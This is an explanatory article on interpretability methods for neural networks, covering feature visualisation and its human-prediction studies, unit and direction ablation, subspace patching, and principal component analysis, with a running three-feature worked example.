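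A diversity term can recover both A and C. Suppose the program optimises two inputs at once, without R, and subtracts μ times the cosine similarity of their feature strengths. Two copies of the blend score 2 − μ in total. One input with A alone and one with C alone score 1, since their similarity is zero. This is the best pair when μ is above 1. We can work out the right μ in this example because we know the features, which nobody does in a real network. A μ that is too high will make the inputs differ even when the unit responds to only one feature.

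### Why text is harder

The search requires changing the input in small steps, which is possible with the brightness of a pixel but not with discrete tokens. A program can compute a gradient for a token's vector, but a step along that gradient generally produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any token.

The usual workaround is to use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, run the model on the shortlisted candidates and keep those that raise the activation. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method developed to test language models against adversarial prompts, works this way. It does nothing to keep the text fluent, so the result is often a string of unrelated fragments.

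Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended the method to search for fluency and activation together. Their algorithm looks for prompts for which it can find no alternative that is both more fluent and more activating. They applied it to neurons, output scores and arbitrary directions, and argue that it shows how a model's internals respond to text slightly unlike anything in a dataset. *ContextBench* (2025) builds on this algorithm by having a language model help rewrite the prompts, and presents a benchmark for such methods. It also recommends targeting the features of sparse autoencoders, arguing that they are more precise than neurons.

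### What people can predict from the images

A feature visualisation is useful only if people learn something correct from it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Inception-V1, the image classifier for which *Feature Visualization* had developed its method. Participants saw some reference images that activated a channel strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The reference images were either synthetic images or natural photographs from ImageNet, which were originally meant as a simple baseline.

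In the first experiment, with 10 participants, people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones. Guessing would give 50%, and people who saw no reference images scored close to that. When people were correct, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images. In the second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap was wider, with 72% accuracy for synthetic images and 91% for natural ones. When people saw only one reference image instead of nine, and none of the weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to 64% for synthetic images and 73% for natural ones. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference.

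These numbers are closer to a best case than to everyday use, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. The test may also favour natural reference images, since people were judging natural photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to explain how a unit behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether synthetic images help people predict responses to unusual inputs.

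*Feature Visualization* made the more specific claim that synthetic images separate what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), with 323 crowdworkers and two experts, Zimmermann and Borowski themselves. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit. On one copy they placed a square patch where it reduced the activation most, and on the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

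| References shown | Crowdworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Natural, mixed or partly blurred images | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

The experts did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. Two simple rules that used no reference images did almost as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was correct 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose patch covered the less varied part of the picture. Seeing what activated the unit therefore helped, but synthetic images helped no more than natural ones.

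The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they could not always isolate the detail that mattered. People also did better when the difference in activation between the two copies was larger. A finer intervention might reveal an advantage for synthetic images, but so far the evidence for the claim about causes is mainly individual examples.

### A sanity check and a theorem

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) compared how Inception-V1 processes visualisations and photographs. It used the network's last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

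For each layer, they measured the similarity of two images by the rank correlation of their activations. They rescaled this measure so that two photographs from the same class scored 1 and two from different classes scored 0. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, visualisations scored near 0 against photographs of their own class. In those layers, a visualisation of a cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity increased only in the last third.

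Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat also has different textures from a photograph. A difference in the middle layers is harder to dismiss, because units there are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The experiment covered only last-layer units, whose visualisations have to pass back through the whole network, so visualisations of earlier units might not do as badly.

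Geirhos and colleagues then asked when a visualisation guarantees anything about a unit's other responses. They gave an imaginary user the inputs that produce the unit's highest and lowest activations, together with both values, and asked whether the user could predict its activation on a new input. The user can always guess halfway between the two extremes and never be wrong by more than half the range. They proved that no method can guarantee a smaller error if the unit could be any function that a neural network might compute. They also proved that the user can't be sure whether a new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The visualisation becomes reliable only under very strong assumptions, such as that the activation is a straight-line function of a single input variable, and a straight-line function of two or more variables is not enough.

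The three-feature example shows why. Unit 1's activation is highest, at 1, when A and C are present without B, and lowest, at −1, when only B is present. A second unit, with activation 0.9f_A − f_B + 0.1f_C, reaches the same maximum and minimum on the same inputs. But A alone brings it to 0.9 and C alone to 0.1, while either one alone brings unit 1 to 0.5. Perfect visualisations of the two units would therefore be identical, even though A and C activate unit 1 equally and the second unit is activated almost entirely by A.

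The theorems concern the worst case and do not show how often visualisations mislead in practice. They also apply to a dataset search that returns only the extreme examples. A researcher who also looks at inputs from the middle of the range has more information than the imaginary user. In this example, a single input with A alone would distinguish the two units.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can modify a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images.

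### Visualisations as hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for exploring a network, though not for confirming what a unit does, and always together with other evidence such as dataset examples. The dog-fur unit is a good example of this use. The synthetic images suggested an explanation that the researchers might not have considered, which they then checked against photographs.

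The argument about causes also has some force despite the result of Zimmermann and colleagues. If a unit responds to birds and not to branches, adding a branch to the image doesn't increase the activation, so the search is unlikely to add one. A photograph that activates the unit may include a branch simply because birds often perch on them. A strong regulariser weakens the argument, since a generator trained mostly on images of birds on branches may add the branch anyway.

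### Sampling images instead of maximising

Much of the recent work tries to make the images more natural without losing their connection to the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that better regularisers cannot fully solve this problem, because it comes from searching for a maximum. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) means finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). In a space with many dimensions, the most probable point can be very unlike a typical one. For a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions, the most probable point is the origin, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 100 from it.

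The paper proposes drawing samples from a distribution that stays as close as possible to natural images while reaching a chosen average activation. If p(x) is the distribution of natural images, and closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βa(x))

where a larger β gives a higher average activation. In practice, p comes from a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise. At each step, the program nudges the image in the direction that increases the activation.

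We can calculate the effect on unit 1, ignoring B and assuming as before that A is present in one of every hundred inputs and C, independently, in one of every thousand. At β = 10, about 52% of the samples contain A alone, 5% contain C alone, 8% contain both, and the rest contain neither. The blend no longer dominates, but A alone is still about ten times as common as C alone, as in the dataset. At β = 20, the blend makes up 95% of the samples. Constraining the images to be natural therefore helps only at moderate strength, and it again makes rare features easy to overlook.

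The experiments used transcoder features from DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, and compared the new method with MACO and with a method that searches for text prompts for an image generator. For each of 100 features, four people and two AI models rated how clearly sets of four images conveyed a shared concept, without knowing which method had produced each set. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average human rating was 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for the prompt search. The AI models also rated the new method highest.

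However, clear images are not necessarily accurate. Unlike the participants in Borowski and colleagues' study, the raters did not predict a feature's activation on new images. They also did not rate dataset examples. According to the paper itself, a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the model does respond to. The sampling is also slower than ordinary optimisation and needs more memory.

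### Raw channels and sparse autoencoder features

Alternatively, the method may work but single units may be poor targets for it. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, compared raw channels with the features of a sparse autoencoder in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. The generator works on a compressed version of the image, so they optimised that version instead of the pixels. They also added the amount of noise the generator expects at the chosen step, which helped some features and harmed others. They started searches from an image the generator had produced with the target artificially amplified. Searches that started from random noise instead ended in static.

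The raw channels gave confusing results. Visualisations of one channel combined eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, while its dataset examples were dogs, cats and bears. Visualisations of another showed butterfly-like shapes at one stage of the generation process and noise at two others. Both searches had nevertheless raised activation well above the normal range, to 14.3 for the first channel (normally 3 to 5) and 11.7 for the second (normally 2.5 to 3.5).

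The sparse autoencoder's features gave clearer images, including roses, cables and human figures. The most interesting feature's visualisations consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. Its dataset examples had no object or texture in common, and their shared diagonal layout was easy to miss without the visualisations. Synthesis is useful in cases like this, where a ranked list of photographs doesn't make the pattern obvious.

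The comparison less clearly shows that the raw channels are polysemantic. A channel whose dataset examples are all animals might respond to the single, broad concept of animals. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also used different regularisers and amounts of amplification for channels and autoencoder features, because each worked best with its own settings. These settings can greatly change how an image looks. One feature looked like a muddy crowd until they strengthened the random shifts and rotations, and then it looked like cables, matching its dataset examples. They judged all the images by eye, with no independent raters, so the difference between channels and features still needs a blind test.

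## Removing a unit or a direction to see what changes

Dataset examples and synthesised images show which inputs activate a unit, but not what the network does with the activation. A unit might respond only to pictures of beds and still have no effect on the output if every weight leading out of it is zero. To find out whether a unit affects the network's behaviour, a researcher has to change the unit's activity and measure how the behaviour changes.

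### Selectivity and contribution

A unit's selectivity is how unevenly it responds to different kinds of input. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured it in image classifiers with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average across the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for the rest scores 0.8, and a unit that responds equally to every class scores 0. The calculation needs only the unit's column of the activation matrix and the class labels.

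A unit's contribution is the change in the network's behaviour when a researcher removes it. This depends on facts that the column doesn't contain, such as the weights leading out of the unit and whether other units carry the same information. If two perfectly selective units are copies of each other, removing either one may change the network's behaviour very little. A unit with a little information about every class has low selectivity, as Morcos and colleagues point out, but the network may still rely on it.

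### Ablating a unit or a direction

To ablate a unit, a researcher fixes its activation at the same value for every input, so that it no longer carries information. This value is usually zero or the unit's average activation, and the choice affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing channels at their averages did more damage than fixing them at zero. A unit's average can be less typical of its activity than zero is. For example, a unit that is at 0 for 99% of inputs and at 10 for the rest has an average of 0.1, a value it never takes.

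Direction ablation does the same for a direction that need not line up with any unit. If a is the activation vector and v is a vector of length 1, the ablated vector is

a′ = a − (a·v)v

The inner product a·v measures how far the activation vector extends along v. Subtracting that amount of v leaves a vector with no component along v and the same components in every direction perpendicular to v. Setting unit *i* to zero is the special case in which v points along the *i*th axis. Adding mv to the result fixes the component at an average value m instead of zero.

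The three-feature example shows how the two operations differ. The table gives each feature's reading when only that feature is present, at strength 1. The readout is the same as before (the inner product with the feature's direction, followed by a ReLU).

| Removed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| unit 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| unit 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| direction of A | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

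Removing unit 1 eliminates B and weakens A and C. Removing unit 2 leaves B intact but makes A and C indistinguishable, because an input with A alone now gives a reading of 0.25 for both. Only ablating A's direction eliminates A while keeping B and C present and distinguishable, but B and C each lose a quarter of their strength because their directions overlap with A's. So in a layer with superposition, even a researcher who knows a feature's exact direction can't always remove that feature alone.

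Ablating a unit removes a fraction of a feature's reading equal to the square of the feature direction's coordinate on that unit. For A, the fractions are 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.87² ≈ 0.75. If a feature's direction is spread evenly over 100 units, each coordinate is 0.1, so ablating one unit removes 1% of the reading, while ablating the direction removes all of it.

### The dispute over selective units

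Morcos and colleagues ablated units in a small network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They compared each unit's selectivity with how much ablating it raised the network's loss, a measure of its error over the whole test set. The rank correlation was only 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where the more selective channels therefore tended to matter less. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later ones.

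They concluded that a unit's class selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance and that highly selective units might even harm performance. They also warned that studying such units, or synthesising inputs for single units, could be misleading. However, they measured selectivity only for classes and said that the result might not apply to selectivity for features in general.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied with similar experiments but also measured accuracy for each class. One of their networks classified photographs into 365 kinds of place. Its last convolutional layer had a channel that responded most strongly to images of beds. Removing this channel lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing another channel,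 which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered the accuracy of at least one class by more than 10 points, although removing a single channel never changed overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

These figures are consistent because each class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the overall figure by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms together account for roughly half of the 0.2-point overall drop from removing the bed channel.

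Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, but they also found that it caused a larger drop in accuracy on the class that unit affected most. Since both results came from the same ablations of the same network, the choice of measure explains most of the apparent contradiction with Morcos and colleagues.

The second correlation is partly expected, because removing a unit that is active mainly for one class can't do much damage to the others. The size of the drops is more informative, though somewhat inflated, because the largest of 365 class drops will partly reflect chance when each class has only 200 test images. But chance is unlikely to produce a drop of 50 points, or to make the damaged classes match the unit's top images as well as they did.

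Zhou and colleagues also removed channels one after another, each time choosing the channel whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. On average, removing five channels lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number at random made almost no difference. A class therefore depends on a modest group of channels, and no single channel carries all the information.

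Per-class accuracy does not show whether selectivity helps a network as a whole. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up by Amjad and others that reproduced the result of Morcos and colleagues for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they ablated many units together. The paper attributes the difference to redundancy across units. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), pointed out that ablation tests whether a trained network uses its selective units, not whether it needed to learn them. To test whether it did, they added a term to the training objective that controls how selective the units become. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ablating class-selective neurons hurts accuracy more early in training than later.

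David Bau and others (2020), cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), found units with recognisable meanings and changed the network's behaviour by manipulating them. In an image generator, for example, switching off a set of units associated with trees removed trees from the generated scenes. This is stronger evidence of what the units do than a fall in accuracy, because the output changes in the specific way we would expect from their apparent meaning.

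Hu and colleagues also cite recent work by Alish Dipani and N. Apurva Ratan Murty as evidence that selectivity poorly predicts importance for a task. Their conference abstract, *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (2026), instead examines how well 35 vision models predict activity in human brain regions selective for categories such as faces and scenes. Lesion tests showed that the models' own units selective for these categories were neither necessary nor sufficient for this prediction. That is a reason not to equate these units with the brain regions, but it doesn't show how much the models need them to recognise faces.

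### Effects too small to measure

In language models, a single neuron's effect can be smaller than the error in measuring it. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and measured how much the loss on the reasoning tokens rose. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, measured in nats, so a rise of 0.001 nats means that the probability fell by about 0.1%.

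Ablating a single neuron changed the loss by a median of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats. Mishra estimated the noise floor by making a change no larger than a rounding error, which shifted the loss by about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ nats, four times the median effect of a neuron. When Mishra split the data in half and ranked the neurons on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.059. Ablating larger groups gave more consistent rankings, with a correlation of 0.367 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.781 for groups of 100.

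The effects of single neurons also failed to predict the effects of groups. Mishra compared the effect of removing a whole group with the sum of its members' separate effects, for 50 groups of 100 neurons. Removing the whole group raised the loss in 90% of cases, but the sum was negative in all 50. Mishra interprets this as cancellation between neurons. A small systematic error in each measurement could also explain it, since the error would add up over a hundred measurements that are mostly below the noise floor, so the evidence that single effects are unreliable is stronger than the evidence for either explanation.

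Averaging over tokens can also hide an effect, just as overall accuracy hid the effect of the bed channel. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.24 nats on one token in ten thousand and had no effect elsewhere, the average effect would be 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats. The neuron would look unimportant, even though removing it reduced the probability of the correct token by about a fifth on the affected tokens. Measuring each neuron's effect on the tokens that activate it would be a fairer test of whether it has a specific function.

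Mishra's experiments on attention heads also show how much the choice of measure matters. An attention head moves information between tokens and is large enough for its effect to be measurable. The loss on the final answer is a poor basis for ranking heads, because the model has usually stated the answer in its reasoning already and can copy it with near certainty, so removing most heads barely changes the loss. In two models with 1.5 billion parameters, removing the heads ranked lowest by this measure left accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower than removing the heads ranked lowest using the reasoning tokens.

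### Neurons that stand in for others

A researcher can also find a small set of neurons that predicts a behaviour and conclude too quickly that the behaviour is located there. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested such a claim about hallucination, in which a language model states something false or unsupported. They had Gemma 3 4B answer each question ten times and kept the questions it always or never got right. They trained a classifier on the activity of 348,160 neurons to distinguish the two sets of questions. The training penalised the sum of the classifier's absolute weights, which drives most of them to zero and so selects a few neurons.

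The selected neurons predicted hallucination best on biomedical questions, where the classifier had a 97% chance of ranking a hallucinated answer above a correct one, compared with 81% on general trivia and 63% on questions from web searches. But the selection was far from unique. Across the three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one unselected neuron. When two neurons carry nearly the same signal, the penalty tends to keep only one, and small differences in the data can determine which.

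Cavus and colleagues tested this by repeating the selection on resampled data. The overlap between two selections, measured as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.45 to 0.69 depending on the questions. They also trained classifiers with a penalty that spreads weight across correlated neurons. At most a quarter of the originally selected neurons were among the top-ranked neurons in these classifiers.

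Suppressing the nine neurons selected for trivia lowered accuracy modestly, from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a causal effect beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compared suppression with the unmodified model, not with suppression of random neurons. Also, if the selected neurons caused hallucination, suppressing them might be expected to raise accuracy. The result supports using these neurons to detect hallucination more than it supports treating them as its cause.

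### Removing a direction or a group

If many units share a feature, removing the feature's direction should have a much larger effect than removing one of the units. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) made this comparison using a language model with 125 million parameters. One unit in the model's first layer distinguished common function words and punctuation from content words. Ablating the unit's output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Projecting the corresponding direction out of the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as projecting out a random direction. For a unit that detected sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

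Oskin takes this to mean that many units carry each feature, and recommends ablating directions in networks with this kind of redundancy. Removing larger parts of the model also pointed to redundancy. Oskin had replaced part of each feed-forward layer with units that compute fuzzy logic, such as "A and not B". Ablating these units in all twelve layers at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, whereas the increases from ablating them one layer at a time added up to only about 3.5 nats.

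The comparison comes from an unusual architecture, since ordinary feed-forward layers don't contain logic units, and the units Oskin examined were among the few that were easy to read. Oskin reports the unit's effect in nats and the direction's effect as a ratio, so the figures don't show how many times larger the direction's effect was. A random direction is also a lenient control, because activations may vary much less along it, in which case projecting it out removes less. A control with matched variance would be fairer, although variance is a poor guide to importance.

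Removing a group of units can also damage one ability much more than others. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, assigned the units of a model for images, sound and text to positions on a two-dimensional sheet and trained the model so that nearby units responded similarly. They then identified face-selective units by comparing responses to faces and objects, as neuroscientists do. When they suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the model's vision component, the model almost completely lost the ability to identify faces but still recognised bodies, scenes and objects fairly well. Suppressing the units selective for bodies, scenes or objects left face identification almost intact, so the loss was not just a result of removing many units.

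Increasing activity had the opposite effect. When AlKhamissi and colleagues drove 15% of the face-selective units, the model classified nearly every image as containing a face. The same intervention on units selective for bodies, scenes or objects had a similar but much weaker effect. These results are good evidence that face-selective units matter collectively, but they don't show that any single unit does. Average selectivity in the face region was modest, with responses to faces and other images differing by about a third of a standard deviation.

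The spatial training made the units easy to target as a cluster, but such an effect may not require it. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that researchers can ablate selective units in ordinary models in the same way. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle ablated such units in vision models trained without labels and found that removing the units for different categories caused distinct recognition deficits.

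### When later components compensate

An ablation changes the input to every later part of the network, and those parts may respond in ways that hide the damage. Hu and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda ablated attention heads in language models. Later components partly compensated, by an amount that varied between inputs.

Suppose an early component adds 2 to the score for the correct answer and others add 1, for a total of 3. A later component adds half of any shortfall below 3, so it normally adds nothing. If a researcher removes the early component, the score drops to 1, the later component adds 1, and the final score is 2. The measured effect is 1, although the early component had been contributing 2. The researcher can find the direct contribution by holding the later component at its original activity while removing the early one.

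The effect of ablating a component measures how much the network's behaviour depends on it. This effect can be smaller than what the component was adding before the intervention, so a small effect is weak evidence that the component was inactive.

Ablations can also exaggerate a component's role, because later parts of the network may receive activations unlike any they normally process. Hu and colleagues describe a parallel from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts a zebra finch's singing at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing removes the region's own function and also disrupts downstream circuits.

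### Changing behaviour through an unused pathway

Instead of removing the component along a direction, a researcher can replace it with the component from a different input. This is called subspace patching. If a is the original activation vector and b is the vector from the other input, the patched vector is

a′ = a + (b·v − a·v)v

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that a patch along v can change the output to match the other input by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The network may therefore not store the relevant information along v, even when the patch works.

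In one example network, three units have activations (x, 0, x) for an input x, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. The output is therefore always x and comes entirely from unit 3. Unit 1 tracks the input but has no effect on the output, while unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero.

Now take v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which points midway between units 1 and 2. The activations are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (3, 0, 3) for an input of 3. Patching the component along v from the second into the first gives (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This is the same output as for an input of 3, even though the patch left unit 3 unchanged. The output changed because the difference in unit 1 between the two inputs, patched along v, switched on unit 2.

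Makelov and his colleagues reported cases of this in language models, including when the models recalled facts or completed a sentence with the right name. They argued that researchers need evidence beyond a successful patch to show that the model normally uses the direction, but they didn't reject subspace patching altogether.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and others argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. A test based on the definition could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and his colleagues would accept. Wu and others also attributed the illusions reported in practice to how the original experiments trained and evaluated the directions.

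The dispute is partly about whether an intervention is meant to control a network's output or to explain how the network computes it. The patch in the three-unit network controls the output perfectly but gives the wrong explanation. Checking the patched activations would reveal the problem, because no real input activates unit 2. This check is harder in a large model, where a pathway may be inactive on the test data but active on other inputs.

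## Principal component analysis of a layer

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the orthogonal directions along which a layer's activations vary most, using only the activation matrix. These directions are candidates for ablation or patching, which require a researcher to have a direction already.

### From the activation matrix to its components

Take an activation matrix with N rows and d columns. The calculation has four steps:

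1. Centre the matrix by subtracting the average row, μ, from every row. Call the result X.
2. Form the covariance matrix S = XᵀX/N, which has a row and a column for each unit. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the units, and the other entries measure how far two units rise and fall together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of S, which are the vectors v of length 1 for which Sv = λv, and sort them from the largest λ to the smallest. These are the principal components.
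4. Project each centred row onto the components by taking inner products. The results are the row's scores.

The variance of the activations along any direction v is vᵀSv. The first component is the direction with the largest variance, and the second is the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to the first. Each λ is the variance of the scores on its component, and the λs add up to the total variance of the units. A component's explained variance is its share of that total. If the first component explains 60%, describing each row only by its score on that component loses 40% of the total squared distance from the mean.

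Explained variance depends on which inputs are in the dataset and on the scale of the activations. If one unit's activations vary much more than those of the other units, the first component can align almost entirely with that unit. The sign of a component is arbitrary, because −v is an eigenvector whenever v is.

A researcher can also use the first k components to rebuild a simplified version of the layer's activations:

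X̂ = XVₖVₖᵀ

Here Vₖ has the first k components as its columns, and adding μ back to each row undoes the centring. No other set of k directions gives a smaller squared error. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses this method, with k from 1 to 50, to find which components account for the similarity between a vision model's representational geometry and human behavioural data. According to *Representation Learning* (2012), a linear autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds its input without any nonlinearity, learns essentially the same representation as PCA.

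### Two runs of the three-feature example

If features are independent and act on the layer by addition, the covariance matrix is a sum with one term per feature:

S = σ₁²w₁w₁ᵀ + σ₂²w₂w₂ᵀ + … + σₙ²wₙwₙᵀ

Here σᵢ² is the variance of feature *i*'s strength. If the feature has strength 1 with probability p and is otherwise absent, σᵢ² equals p(1 − p).

Suppose first that A, B and C are each present in 10% of inputs, so each has a variance of 0.09. Because the three directions are evenly spaced around the plane, AAᵀ + BBᵀ + CCᵀ is 1.5 times the identity matrix I, and so

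S = 0.09 × 1.5 × I = 0.135 I

The activations vary equally in every direction, so any two perpendicular directions are valid components. On a real sample, the software will return a pair determined by chance, each with about half the variance. The result does not show that there are three features, because two independent features at right angles, each present in about 16% of inputs, would have the same covariance matrix.

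Now suppose that A is present in 20% of inputs and B and C in 2% each. Their variances are 0.16, 0.0196 and 0.0196, and the covariance matrix is

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.0645 | 0.0608 |
| Unit 2 | 0.0608 | 0.1347 |

The first component lies along A and accounts for 85% of the variance (λ = 0.170). The second is the perpendicular direction (0.87, −0.5) and accounts for the other 15% (λ = 0.029). A projects to 0 on the second component, B to −0.87 and C to 0.87.

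The first component lines up with A only because B and C are equally common. If C were present in 5% of inputs, the component would tilt about 5 degrees away from A. The second component is more misleading, because B and C are independent and neither lies along it. A researcher who looked at the inputs at each end would find B at one and C at the other, and might conclude that the layer represents a single scale from B to C. Ablating this component would remove three quarters of the reading for both B and C.

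### At most one component per dimension

In any layer with d units, the covariance matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors, so PCA can return at most d directions. If the layer represents n > d features, at least n − d of them cannot have a component of their own. Two features whose directions are not perpendicular can't both be components. In the three-feature example, no two directions are perpendicular, so at most one of the three features can be a component.

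The covariance matrix S doesn't contain enough information to identify the features, so the problem isn't limited to eigenvectors. If the features are uncorrelated and the columns of W are their directions, each multiplied by that feature's standard deviation, then S = WWᵀ. For any n × n rotation matrix Q, the matrix WQ gives the same S, since (WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ. The columns of WQ are generally a different set of directions, and we can't tell from S which set the layer uses.

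Some of the information that PCA misses is in the individual rows, which it summarises by their variances and covariances. In the three-feature example, a plot of the two units would show that the rows take only seven distinct values, but the PCA summary does not. Sparse autoencoders can recover more directions than dimensions in some conditions because they also rely on few features being present at once.

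The number of components needed to explain most of a layer's variance does not measure how many features the layer represents. A hundred features packed into ten dimensions need at most ten components, and a single feature can need many if its activations follow a curve.

### Summarising variation that many inputs share

PCA works well for summarising the main ways in which a set of vectors differ. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used it to study the characters a language model can play. They had three models answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard. For each role, they averaged the activations in a middle layer over all response tokens, taking separate averages for responses that fully and partly played the role. They then ran PCA on the resulting 377 to 463 vectors per model.

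Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance. The first component had fantastical characters at one end and roles such as evaluator and reviewer at the other. The roles' positions on this component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The models' default assistant persona was close to one extreme of this component but nearer the middle of the other leading components. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the first component as a measure of how much a persona resembles the assistant.

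The later components were harder to name and less consistent across models. The third component in Gemma, for example, was nearly perpendicular in this sense to the third component in the other two models. The low dimensionality applies only to averages over roles. On ordinary chat responses, the persona components explained 19% to 34% of the variance in activations, and the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the text.

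*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a principal component analysis of 385 directions for personality traits in a language model. The first component explained 37% of the variance and was related to intellectual refinement and competence. The second explained 22% and was related to interpersonal warmth. A 1968 study of how people judge the similarity of trait words found much the same two dimensions. The components describe how the traits are arranged as a group, so a single trait doesn't have to lie along any of them.

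### A direction from paired prompts

If a researcher chooses inputs that differ mainly in one concept, the first component may be a usable direction for that concept. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) based a method called linear artificial tomography (LAT) on this in *Representation Engineering*. To find a direction for truthfulness, they gave a model questions with answers and asked it to consider the amount of truthfulness in each answer. They recorded the activations at the last token, grouped the inputs into pairs, subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and scaled the differences to the same length. They called the first principal component of these differences the "reading vector", and its inner product with a new activation vector gave a truthfulness score. Between 5 and 128 pairs were usually enough.

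They tested LAT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using three sizes of the language model LLaMA-2-Chat. Choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability was correct 32% of the time on average, and asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words was correct 47% of the time. LAT was correct 57% to 61% of the time, depending on which examples were used to find the vector. PCA used no labels, but choosing the layer and the sign of the vector still required a few labelled examples.

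Zou and colleagues state that reading a concept accurately from a direction shows only that the two are correlated. To establish more than correlation, they recommend changing the activations along the direction, removing the component along it to see whether performance falls, and restoring that component to see whether performance recovers.

The order of subtraction within each pair affects the result of PCA. Suppose the difference between the positive and negative members of each pair is (1, e), where the first coordinate is the concept and e is irrelevant variation with mean 0 and variance 0.25. PCA starts by subtracting the mean difference, (1, 0), which removes the concept. Only e remains, so the first component is (0, 1), perpendicular to the concept direction. If we reverse the sign of half the differences at random, the mean becomes about 0 and the variances along the two axes are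 1 and 0.25. The first component is then (1, 0), which accounts for 80% of the variance.

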